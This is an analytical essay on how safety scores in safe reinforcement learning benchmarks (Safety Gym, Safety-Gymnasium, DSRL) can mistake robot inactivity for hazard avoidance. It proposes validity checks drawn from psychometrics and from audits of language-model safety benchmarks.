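A robot that moves too poorly to reach the limit also gets a perfect safety score. In Wagner and colleagues' results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, CPO and C-TRPO both had a safety probability of 100%, but CPO's return was 880 and C-TRPO's was 4.2. The CPO robot hopped along below the limit while the C-TRPO robot hardly got anywhere, and both had a cost of practically zero.

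The cost also doesn't depend on the direction of travel, so a robot that walks the wrong way at a moderate speed gets a nearly perfect safety score. For a robot that moves in a plane, Ji and colleagues calculate speed as √(*v*ₓ² + *v*ᵧ²), which is the same forwards and backwards. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that PCPO, a method related to CPO, "walks backwards" on the Ant task. In one version of the task, its mean return was −1,510 and its mean cost was 0.04. In the other, its mean return was −2,916 and its mean cost was 0.38.

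Harsh conditions partly explain the backward walk. Rao and colleagues trained the constrained methods with a cost limit of zero and added an adversary that disturbs the robot, either to make it break the limit or to keep it from doing its task. PCPO's returns also varied widely between the five seeds, so some of its policies probably walked backwards much further than others. In Ji and colleagues' tests, with a cost limit of 25 and no adversary, PCPO's Ant walked forwards and earned a return of 2,276 with a cost of 10. The backward walk therefore doesn't prove that PCPO is a bad method, but it does show that a robot can get a low cost either by obeying the speed limit or by failing at the task.

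Speed limits are relevant to safety because a robot that moves quickly near people has less time to stop and hits harder if it fails to. An agent that runs just below a limit without ever crossing it has also learned precise control. The C-TRPO policy on Hopper evidently hadn't, but only the return distinguishes it from an agent that had.

### Low cost with high return

The human runs and Latyshev and colleagues' agent show that low cost doesn't require poor performance. Theoretical support comes from work on safety filters, which check each action before the robot carries it out and replace those that are too dangerous. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter need not hold back learning, although many researchers believed that such filters do.

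Their proof concerns a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the agent to a state from which it can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. A policy that only takes safe actions never triggers the filter, so it earns the same return with or without it. Any policy becomes safe once its actions go through the filter, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy does. The highest return with the filter is therefore *R*_safe, and an agent that learns well enough behind a perfect filter loses nothing in the second bracket of the equation above.

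The theorem doesn't remove the first bracket, because an Ant behind a perfect filter would still have to run below the speed limit. The proof also assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe. In experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered agents, so safety seems to have reduced returns little, if at all, on those tasks.

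As with Lin and colleagues' shield, however, when a policy runs behind a filter, a low cost is evidence about the whole system, not about what the policy has learned. Even an untrained policy would have a cost of zero behind a perfect filter.

Rao and colleagues built safety into the policy itself. Their agent, JointSAC, learns to estimate each action's future return and its safety value, which reflects how close the agent will come to failure at its worst moment. The agent rates an action by roughly the smaller of the two, so a large reward can't make up for poor safety the way it can with a penalty. The safety value is scaled up so that it normally matters only when failure is near.

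In tests on 11 control tasks, eight of them with speed limits, JointSAC's highest mean cost on any task was 0.03 over 1,500 episodes. On one version of the two-legged Walker task, it had a return of 2,057 and a cost of 0.02, compared with 1,178 and 1.52 for PPO-Lagrangian. Here the more capable agent was also the safer one, the opposite of the pattern among the eleven methods on the Goal task. In a few tasks, another method had a higher return than JointSAC but more violations.

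JointSAC has an advantage over other agents because it relies on a continuous measure of how far each state is from failure and on complete information about the state. A Safety Gym robot receives only a signal at each step showing whether it has done something unsafe. Rao and colleagues' proof that the method finds the best safe policy applies to problems with finitely many states, not to the neural networks in their experiments. They also didn't test JointSAC on navigation.

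Rao and colleagues included a safety filter among their baselines, and it earned less reward than JointSAC on 10 of the 11 tasks. This doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, which applies to a perfect filter and an agent that has finished learning. A learned filter may block safe actions and so reduce the agent's reward.

### When standing still is the safe thing to do

Someone who only wants to know whether a robot will hurt anybody could object to this criticism. A warehouse robot that stops whenever it is unsure is safe, and the reason it stopped doesn't matter to the people around it. By that standard, a motionless Doggo deserves its good score.

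The objection is correct for robots that can stop without danger, but not for a helicopter in the air or a car in fast traffic. Even in Safety Gym, standing still isn't always enough, because the gremlins in the Button task move and can run into the robot. The objection also concerns only whether the robot is harmless now. If engineers later improve its walking, the robot will start to meet hazards, and its earlier cost of zero is no evidence that it can avoid them.

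An agent that does the task badly can also have a high cost. In Ji and colleagues' results for the Button task at Level 1, CUP's policy for a model racing car had a return of 0.04 and a cost of 131, and TRPO-Lagrangian's policy for the Doggo robot had a return of 0.01 and a cost of 32. Both robots failed at the task and exceeded the cost budget. Incompetence can therefore lower or raise the cost, depending on whether the robot stays put, drives away or wanders among the hazards. This makes the error hard to correct, because one can't just mark down the safety of every agent with a low return.

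All the benchmark results here give return beside cost, which offers readers some protection. Nobody who sees a return of 0.0 next to a violation of 0.021 will conclude that Doggo has learned to navigate safely. Intermediate cases are easier to miss. RCPO's Point robot, with a return of 13.9 and a cost of 24.7, may simply have driven half as much as PPO's, but without that comparison it appears to have learned both to reach its targets and to keep its distance from hazards.

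## How does confusing these things distort research claims?

An abstract usually has room for only a sentence or two about safety, so it summarizes a table of returns and costs as a claim that a method satisfies its constraints or is safer than other methods. This claim can be accurate by the paper's metric and still mislead readers who take "safe" to mean that the robot avoids hazards.

### One robot, two verdicts

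Researchers who train agents on DSRL, the collection of recorded runs, usually divide an agent's average episodic cost by the budget. They call the result the normalised cost, and they call the agent safe if it is at most 1. The budget, however, differs between papers. For tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Keswani and colleagues use a budget of 10. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use budgets of 20, 40 and 80 and average the three normalised costs. Here is what happens to a robot with an average cost of 15:

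| Budget | Normalised cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | Unsafe |
| 20 | 0.75 | Safe |
| 25 | 0.60 | Safe |
| 40 | 0.38 | Safe |
| 80 | 0.19 | Safe |
| Average over 20, 40 and 80 | 0.44 | Safe |

The averaging makes the test more lenient than its lowest budget suggests. If a robot behaves the same way under all three budgets, its averaged score is its cost times about 0.029, the average of 1/20, 1/40 and 1/80. It therefore passes with any cost up to about 34, which is about 70% over the lowest budget of 20.

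Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded runs and ignores the budget, is a real example. On the Goal task at Level 1 with the Car robot, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 1.54, or a cost of about 15, and mark the method as unsafe. Su and colleagues report 0.33, or about 11, and mark it as safe. The two groups trained their agents separately, but the returns were also close, at 0.35 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 is the best run in the data. Swapping the budgets would have reversed both verdicts, because a cost of 11 exceeds Keswani and colleagues' budget of 10 and a cost of 15 passes Su and colleagues' averaged test.

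Different budgets don't explain every disagreement. FISOR, a method that aims to avoid violations altogether, had a cost of about 3 when Keswani and colleagues tested it on a task where a drone flies between boundaries. When Su and colleagues tested it on the same task, its normalised cost was 2.52, which corresponds to a cost of about 43. Keswani and colleagues reported the favourable result despite using the stricter budget, so the gap presumably comes from differences in training.

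Su and colleagues' own method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), discards recorded runs that exceed the budget and relabels the rest so that each appears to use up the budget exactly. They write in the abstract that B2R "satisfies safety constraints in 35 out of 38 safety-critical tasks". That is correct for the averaged score, but one of the 35 is a driving task called easysparse, for which a more detailed table gives normalised costs of 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The agent stayed within the budgets of 10 and 40 but slightly exceeded the budget of 20, with a cost of 21.6. The excess may well be chance, but readers of the abstract can't know that a task can be counted as safe when the agent exceeds one of its budgets.

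The pass mark also affects which of two passing methods looks better. Su and colleagues also compared B2R with FISOR under stricter budgets of 10 and 5. On a task where a four-legged robot had a speed limit, B2R had a return of 0.97 and used 99% of its budget of 10, while FISOR had a return of 0.89 and never broke the limit. They concluded that B2R strikes a better balance and that FISOR can be too conservative. This conclusion is right if the budget is a real allowance, like a battery charge, but FISOR is the better choice for someone who wants no violations.

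### Budgets that rise with difficulty

A budget can also vary between tasks within one paper. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) study agents that don't know the true cost. Their method, PbCRL, learns a cost function from comparisons between pairs of runs and from labels marking each run as safe or unsafe. They set the budget at 5 for speed limits, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button, and explain that they scaled it with difficulty.

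Raising the budget for harder tasks makes comparisons more informative, because methods tend to fail or stop doing the task when a budget is far out of reach, as a budget of 2 was for PPO-Lagrangian in Latyshev and colleagues' Button test. But a policy can then be called "safe" with twice as much contact with dangers in Button as in Goal, even though the same contact would harm a person just as much in either task.

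The table shows Li and colleagues' results on the three navigation tasks, with return first and true cost second. RLSF and PPO-BT also learn their constraints from preferences, while PPO-Lagrangian receives the true cost.

| Task | Budget | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.5 / 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 4.8 / 36.2 |
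| Button | 40 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 9.0 / 38.3 |

PbCRL meets all three budgets. If the same policies were held to the common budget of 25, PbCRL would fail on Push and Button, and only RLSF would pass on every task.

According to the abstract, PbCRL "outperforms state-of-the-art baselines in terms of safety and reward". But on all six Safety-Gymnasium tasks in the paper, RLSF had a lower cost than PbCRL, and PPO-BT had a higher return. PbCRL is best only when the two measures are combined, as the method with the highest return within the cost budget, and then only on five of the six tasks. The exception is Walker2d, a task with a speed limit, where PPO-BT kept within the budget of 5 with a cost of 4.91 and had a return of 2,807, compared with 2,659 for PbCRL.

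Li and colleagues evidently use "safety" to mean closeness to the budget. They calculate a "bias", the distance between a method's cost and the budget in either direction. On Goal, RLSF stays well below the budget and has a bias of 11.8, while PPO-BT exceeds the budget and has a bias of about 7, so PPO-BT does better by this measure.

The measure suits their research question, which is whether a learned constraint matches the hidden one, because a constraint that is too strict is also a mistake. RLSF's return of −2.0 on Button also suggests that its low cost there comes from failing at the task. It would therefore have been accurate to claim that PbCRL "keeps closer to the intended budget", and this would have been impressive, since PbCRL came nearly as close as an agent that knew the true cost. The word "safety" makes it sound as if PbCRL touched fewer hazards than its rivals.

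### What counts as a failure?

*ROSARL* avoids budgets by reporting a failure rate. In its version of the Goal task, touching a hazard ends the episode, and any other episode stops after at most 1,000 steps. Hazards therefore have a consequence that they lack in Safety Gym, and a single contact matters. In these respects, the failure rate measures hazard avoidance better than an average cost does.

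It is hard to classify a robot that neither touches a hazard nor reaches its goal. ROSARL defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, but it compares only policies that are certain to reach some end state, which excludes a robot that stands still forever. In a simulation with a time limit, the same robot runs out of time. Counting that as a success means the failure rate measures only collisions and an idle robot gets a perfect score, while counting it as a failure mixes collisions with slowness.

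Suppose one robot hits a hazard in 5 of 100 episodes and runs out of time in 35, while another hits a hazard in 40 and finishes the other 60. If both kinds of episode count as failures, each robot has a failure rate of 40%, even though the second hits a hazard in eight times as many episodes, a difference that matters to anyone working beside it.

Episode length is ambiguous in a similar way. In one of ROSARL's experiments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and loses 0.1 points per step, so a short episode should indicate efficiency. But falling into lava also ends the episode, and when the lava penalty was small, the agent's episodes were short because it fell in. The paper plots episode length beside the failure rate, which prevents this misreading.

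Ending the episode on contact also makes it easy to confuse the failure rate per episode with the crash rate per step. A robot that always crashes after 50 steps and one that always crashes after 500 both fail in 100% of episodes, but over 1,000 steps the first crashes twenty times and the second twice.

ROSARL concludes that its method learns "safer policies than popular constraint-based approaches". The method's much lower failure rate supports this for the task tested. The constraint-based methods were given a budget of zero, which Lagrangian methods handle badly, although ROSARL reports that zero was the best setting found for them. The new method also had a lower return than they did, so part of the improvement could come from the agent doing less.

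### Guarantees about states, scores about averages

Some methods are designed for a stricter kind of safety than their experiments measure. Keswani and colleagues train their method, FOCAL, to avoid every violation but score it on average cost. In their abstract, they introduce a state-by-state idea of safety and end by saying that FOCAL "satisfies the constraints on all evaluated tasks". A reader could easily conclude that the agents never entered an unsafe state.

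In the experiments, average cost stayed within 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites. On the Button task at Level 2, FOCAL's average cost was about 9, so the robot did something unsafe about nine times per episode. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that the results show safety under the usual scoring rule "rather than state-wise constraint satisfaction", and their conclusion says that FOCAL offers no state-by-state guarantee. The problem is limited to the abstract, but many people read only the abstract.

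Even the claim about average cost depends on averaging over training runs. On the Goal task at Level 2, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that large is possible only if one run's normalised cost was about 1.9 and the other two were close to zero. So one of the three trained policies must have had a cost of about 19, nearly twice the budget. A robot can run only one of these policies, so an average within budget doesn't show that the policy it runs is within budget.

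Keswani and colleagues also checked how well FOCAL recognises danger. On three tasks, FOCAL had classified its chosen action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation in the same episode. For one of the tasks, in which a car drives in a circle, the published error rates imply that about 16% of all steps came before a violation. If the test consisted of 20 episodes of 300 steps, at least four episodes must have contained a violation. The main results give a normalised cost of 0.00 for this task, so the two results presumably come from different test runs. The 0.00 therefore does not prove that the agent never leaves the permitted area.

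Su and colleagues present a theorem that, under B2R, an episode's cost will stay within the budget with high probability and the average cost will be below the budget. They report only average costs in their experiments, so their results provide no direct evidence for the claim about single episodes.

The theorem also doesn't follow from its stated assumptions, which are roughly that the agent's predicted total cost is at least *δ*/2 below the budget and that its prediction errors add up to less than *δ* on average. With a budget of 20 and a *δ* of 4, an agent could predict a cost of 18 and underestimate it by 3.6 every time, so that its actual cost is always 21.6. Both assumptions hold, and the theorem bounds the average cost at 19.6, but the agent exceeds the budget in every episode.

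The proof shows only that the cost will probably stay below the budget plus *δ*/2, then wrongly treats this as staying within the budget. For the average cost, it also assumes that prediction errors cancel out, which the theorem doesn't list as an assumption. Adding that assumption would limit the average in the example to at most 18, so a weaker form of the result can probably be proved. Su and colleagues fairly describe the analysis as initial and based on simplified assumptions, but it shouldn't be cited as a guarantee that a robot trained this way will keep to its budget.

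### How CPO changed places

A claim can also be true in one suite and false in another. Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO in 2017 as a method that keeps each policy update within the cost limit, and it met its constraints in their experiments. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeded the limit on nearly all Safety Gym tasks.

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors. CPO can't calculate exactly how an update will change the average cost, so it uses a simplified estimate based on recent episodes. If the estimate is wrong, an update that seems acceptable can push the average cost over the limit. Ray and colleagues inferred that Safety Gym's tasks were harder than the ones where CPO had succeeded.

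Difficulty is probably part of the answer, but the suites also measure different things. The 2017 experiments included tasks in which a robot runs in a circle between fixed boundaries. Success on those tasks was good evidence that CPO could train a robot to stay within fixed boundaries, but much weaker evidence that it could train one to steer around Safety Gym's hazards, whose positions change every episode.

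CPO's position changed again in later tests. In Ray and colleagues' tests with the Point robot, CPO's cost rate was nearly twice that of TRPO-Lagrangian. In the later Safety-Gymnasium tests by Eckel and colleagues, Wagner and colleagues, and Tetteh and Fleming, CPO had the lower average cost. ROSARL also found a lower total cost for CPO than for TRPO-Lagrangian and described this as consistent with Ray and colleagues' benchmarks, although their averages for the Point robot show the opposite.

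These studies differ in budget, training time and software, so it isn't possible to say which caused the change. However, CPO's Point robot earned as much return as ordinary PPO's in Ray and colleagues' tests, but very little in the later tests on the Goal task. CPO seems to have gone from an active robot with a high cost to an inactive one with a low cost. Calling it safer would mistake poor task performance for hazard avoidance.

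### Do the errors cancel out?

A researcher could accept all these criticisms and reply that progress only requires comparing methods. If everyone uses the same imperfect metric, its faults affect all methods alike, and the better method still ranks higher. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight.

The two DSRL papers can be used to test this because both report results for the same five older methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, or 45 verdicts per paper. Keswani and colleagues' table has 7 safe verdicts, and Su and colleagues' has 15, including the same 7. The order of the methods is more stable. When the five methods are ranked by cost, the rank correlation between the papers averages about 0.7 over the nine tasks. On the two Goal tasks it is 0.9, so comparing costs there would lead to much the same conclusions from either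 paper. On the two Button tasks it is only 0.2 and 0.3.

This supports the defence in part, since a change of budget affects a ranking by cost less than it affects a verdict of safe or unsafe. But agreement between two uses of the same metric is evidence of reliability, not validity. Both papers rank the five methods identically on the task with the four-legged Ant robot, with CPQ the safest at a cost of zero. Its return is −1.01 on a scale where 0 is the worst run in the data and 1 is the best. Both papers mark this robot as safe, so the metric gives consistent results, but it is measuring something other than careful running.

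A ranking of methods is reliable only if the errors in their scores are about the same size, or at least smaller than the difference between the scores. For example, two robots might have costs of 10 and 30 on a task that doesn't count damage to a vase. If each spends 5 uncounted steps pushing the vase, the totals are 15 and 35, and the order is still right. But if the first robot avoids hazards by pushing the vase aside for 40 steps, its total is 50, and the order is wrong. Training makes this kind of error more likely because an agent learns to reduce only the costs that are counted.

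Comparisons are therefore most trustworthy between versions of one method that differ in a single part. Keswani and colleagues ran such a test on the Goal task at Level 1. FOCAL generates several candidate actions and picks one, and it makes the candidates less varied when the robot seems close to a violation. The average cost was 8.0 with this adaptive version and between 13.6 and 16.3 with three versions that kept the amount of variety fixed. The return was almost the same, at 0.61 for the adaptive version and 0.59 to 0.62 for the others, so the robot very likely became better at avoiding hazards. That conclusion holds for any cost budget, but which versions count as safe depends on the budget. Only the adaptive version is safe under the budget of 10 that Keswani and colleagues used, while all four would be safe under a budget of 20 and none under a budget of 5.

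## How could a safety score be tested and reported better?

Researchers can test what a cost signal measures with Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, which correlates scores based on that signal with scores for other traits and from other suites. This is a better test than comparing papers that use the same signal, because that comparison can't establish what the signal measures.

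### A study that a small group could run

Suppose researchers measure three traits in two suites. The Goal tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX are a reasonable pair, because different teams wrote them and they calculate cost differently. In each suite, the scores could be:

- **Hazard avoidance:** average episodic cost, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
- **Steadiness:** the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a policy's return across episodes, also reversed.
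- **Task performance:** the number of targets reached per episode.

A policy trained in one suite usually can't run in the other because the robots' sensors differ, so the researchers would compare training recipes, meaning algorithms with fixed settings. They could run each of eight algorithms with five combinations of cost budget and training length, so that the 40 recipes produce policies that vary in both driving skill and caution. Correlations would not be very informative if all the policies were alike.

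Training every recipe twice in each suite takes 160 runs, 80 of them in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues' main experiment took 1,920 runs (eight methods, 24 settings and ten seeds), so the study is feasible. The reliabilities are the correlations between the first and second runs of the same recipes.

### A matrix that supports the cost score and one that doesn't

The numbers in this matrix are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and bold marks correlations between the same trait in different suites.

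| | Avoidance 1 | Steadiness 1 | Performance 1 | Avoidance 2 | Steadiness 2 | Performance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance 1 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Steadiness 1 | 0.30 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Performance 1 | −0.30 | −0.10 | (0.90) | | | |
| Avoidance 2 | **0.70** | 0.20 | −0.20 | (0.90) | | |
| Steadiness 2 | 0.20 | **0.55** | −0.05 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Performance 2 | −0.20 | −0.05 | **0.75** | −0.30 | −0.10 | (0.90) |

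*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to assessments of physical strain at work, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a matrix. The reliabilities should be the highest numbers. Each bold number should be higher than the correlations between different traits, both across suites and within one suite. Only the size of a correlation matters here, not its sign, because a cost score that perfectly tracked bad driving would be just as useless as one that perfectly tracked good driving.

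This matrix passes because recipes with a low cost in one suite tend to have a low cost in the other (0.70), and cost is only weakly related to performance (−0.30 and −0.20).

Now suppose that the cost mostly measures how little the robots do. The table compares the two cases.

| Correlation | Careful robots | Idle robots |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance in suite 1 with avoidance in suite 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
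| Performance in suite 1 with performance in suite 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Avoidance with performance, same suite | −0.30 | −0.85 |
| Avoidance with performance, other suite | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Avoidance in suite 1 with avoidance in suite 2, adjusted for performance | 0.71 | 0.05 |

The two cost scores agree equally well in both cases, so agreement between suites isn't enough to support the cost score. An idle robot has a low cost in any suite. The last row gives the correlation between the cost scores after removing the part of each that the two performance scores can predict. The agreement remains for the careful robots but almost disappears for the idle ones.

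With 40 recipes, the 95% confidence intervals for the two adjusted correlations would be about 0.5 to 0.8 and −0.3 to 0.4, so the study could distinguish these cases. The true intervals would be somewhat wider because recipes that share an algorithm aren't independent.

If careful driving lowers performance, adjusting for performance also removes some of the effect of care. The researchers could check this by rerunning each policy with its hazard sensors switched off, which should raise a careful robot's cost much more than an idle one's.

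### What reinforcement learning has so far

Nobody seems to have published such a matrix for safe reinforcement learning. The closest work is *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021), which defines 43 safety rules for about 30 games and tests seven trained agents from 30 starting points per game. The share of runs in which agents followed a rule had a correlation of 0.69 with their reward.

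Part of that correlation comes from how the rules are defined. One rule for the bowling game measures skill, because it counts any failure to score a strike as unsafe. Other rules are more distinct from performance. In a shooting game, an agent can always keep its gun from overheating by briefly holding fire, yet every agent tested let it overheat.

The positive correlation also contrasts with the −0.90 correlation between return and safety ranking among the eleven methods on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task. Atari players usually lose points or lives when they run into dangers, so good players tend to be safe players. Driving through a hazard in Safety-Gymnasium doesn't reduce the reward. The correlation between safety and performance therefore depends heavily on the task's design.

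Two other papers provide part of the evidence. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) reports that trained models with similar task performance differed widely in how often they followed safety rules, which suggests that the two scores measure different things. *NeuronsGym* (2023) compares a collision count with another safety score on four robot paths, which are far too few to validate either measure. Two of the paths had similar collision counts but very different safety scores, partly because the count ignores how far a robot slides along an obstacle.

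### Scoring agents that do nothing

Researchers have audited safety benchmarks for language models much more thoroughly than those for safe reinforcement learning, and several of their checks would also work on benchmarks that use simulated robots. The easiest is to score an agent with no ability.

In July 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues) audited four benchmarks for language-model agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent runs are unsafe. Its answers are scored by F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe run, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct because 52.7% of the runs are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models tested. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe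 runs would give the program only 0.5, the same as guessing.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar fault in a customer-service test, which counts an agent that returns nothing as successful on some tasks. The benchmark *MultiVerse* (2026) included a check for this fault from the start and reports that a do-nothing agent succeeded on 0 of 397 tasks.

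A navigation benchmark could publish safety scores for a motionless robot and a robot that moves at random, neither of which needs training, beside those of trained robots. The motionless robot's scores would usually be perfect, which would remind readers that a low cost alone is no achievement. If the random robot's average cost were 20, staying within a budget of 25 would take no skill.

Wang and colleagues also found that an agent can score as safe because it is incompetent, as the four-legged Doggo did. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

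### Correlating safety with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, popularised a way to check whether a safety score measures something other than general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests into one capability score, then correlated it with scores on each safety benchmark. A test of ethical knowledge correlated 0.82 with the capability score. The capability tests correlated only 0.68 with one another on average, so the ethics test was no more distinct from general capability than the capability tests themselves were.

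The formula can matter as much as the property it is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while a measure based on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20.

A simulated robot has no obvious equivalent of general capability, so researchers would instead correlate cost with return on the same task. They could do this for several versions of cost, such as the average per episode and the average per target reached, before choosing one. Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have one too.

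A small sample can also mislead. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many safe reinforcement learning papers compare about seven methods.

### Comparing many benchmarks at once

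*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks with the same answer format tended to agree. In a joint analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

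The same thing could happen with robots. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium share a design, so their scores might agree for that reason alone.

Desai and colleagues also devised a relabelling test. They take a benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks for another concept, ignoring signs, and subtract its average correlation with benchmarks for its own concept. A positive result means the benchmark may be mislabelled. A popular test of social bias scored +0.15 when compared with reasoning tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so on average it correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of social bias.

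In the invented example, the idle robots' cost in suite 1 has an average correlation of (0.85 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.80 with performance and a correlation of 0.70 with the other cost score. The difference is 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10, which suggests relabelling the cost as a measure of inactivity. For the careful robots, the difference is 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45, so the cost can keep the label "hazard avoidance".

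Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the questions in a benchmark from the rules for scoring the answers. They scored 13 models' answers to the questions from five benchmarks under all five sets of rules. Changing the rules moved the share of answers rated unsafe more (median standard deviation of 0.155) than changing the questions did (0.099).

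This design would suit simulators well because researchers who store the positions and contacts from a Safety-Gymnasium episode can rescore the same driving with CRAX's graded cost formula, without training anything. If the ranking of methods changes, the ranking depends on the formula as well as the driving. Each agent would still have an advantage under the formula it trained on.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results also show that real evidence can be weaker than the invented matrix for careful robots suggests. Scores for only four of ten types of harm agreed better across benchmarks than with scores for other types of harm in the same benchmark. Fraud passed this test most clearly, with agreement of 0.842 across benchmarks against 0.813 within the same benchmark. Privacy failed badly, at 0.290 against 0.685.

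### Testing whether the score measures one thing

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues audited HELM Safety, a suite of tests for language models. Three of its four relevant datasets had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so they could hardly separate the language models. On the fourth, which had results for 81 language models on 398 usable questions, Stewart and colleagues compared statistical models that predict which questions each language model passes. A statistical model with three underlying abilities predicted unseen results with less error (0.258) than the best one with a single ability (0.322).

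Stewart and colleagues also compared systems from two developers that had equal overall scores for refusing harmful requests, to see whether the systems passed the same questions. The systems differed on 13 questions. When the researchers matched the systems separately within each of three types of question, only one difference remained. Averaging over these types may have caused most of the original differences, but the researchers caution that matching within each type could also have hidden real ones.

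Researchers could treat each layout in a navigation task as a test question. They could fix 300 layouts, run every policy on each, and record whether the policy touched anything dangerous. One policy might fail mainly where objects move and another where the gaps are narrow, which would matter to someone choosing a robot for a busy corridor. Most simulators can already reproduce a layout from a seed, so the main work is running the episodes.

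### Combining likelihood with severity

None of these checks measures how much harm an unsafe event would cause. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of passes and failures. Only 36 graded the severity of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades. Safety engineers normally describe a risk by both its likelihood and its severity, and Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers do the same.

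They also recommend adjusting for how often a danger comes up in real use. For language models, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. One model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which seem like fairly similar results. But requests for sexual content were over a hundred times as common. By the formula, unrefused requests for sexual content are about 800 times as frequent as those about self-harm. (The paper's own table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

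In a hypothetical example, robot K spends 20 steps per episode on a wet floor, and robot L spends 2 steps per episode in contact with a person. Under a standard cost, L looks ten times safer. If a step of contact with a person is 50 times as serious as a step on the wet floor, K scores 20 × 1 = 20 and L scores 2 × 50 = 100, so K is safer. But if people get in the way only a tenth as often in the real building as in the simulator, L's score falls to 10 and L is safer again.

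Ray and colleagues objected to penalties in the reward because nobody knows the right number in advance, and the same objection applies to the severity weights. The problem is less serious in a report than in training, because if the researchers publish separate counts for each danger, a hospital and a warehouse can each apply their own weights to the same results. Weights can also come from existing scales, and Yu and colleagues point to examples such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale used in trauma medicine.

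### When nearly every robot succeeds

*SafeVLA-Bench* provides good evidence that a safety score remains informative even when robots do their tasks well. It adds safety measurements to existing tests of robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The tests use 40 tabletop tasks and 18 kinds of kitchen task, all in simulation.

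An episode is unsafe if the robot breaks any of up to eight kinds of limit. For example, it may not press on furniture with more than 200 newtons, push a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, or tilt an object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. The limits come from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar sources, not from the robots' own results. A limit doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it, as when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

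The severity score for a broken limit is

min(1, (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit)).

For contact with furniture, the severe value is 400 newtons. A force of 201 newtons therefore scores 0.005, a force of 300 scores 0.5, and a force of 400 or more scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, or 0 if it has none.

| Policy | Tasks | Successful episodes | Safe episodes | Average severity |
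|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 0.174 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% | 0.169 |
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 0.104 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 0.255 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 0.233 |

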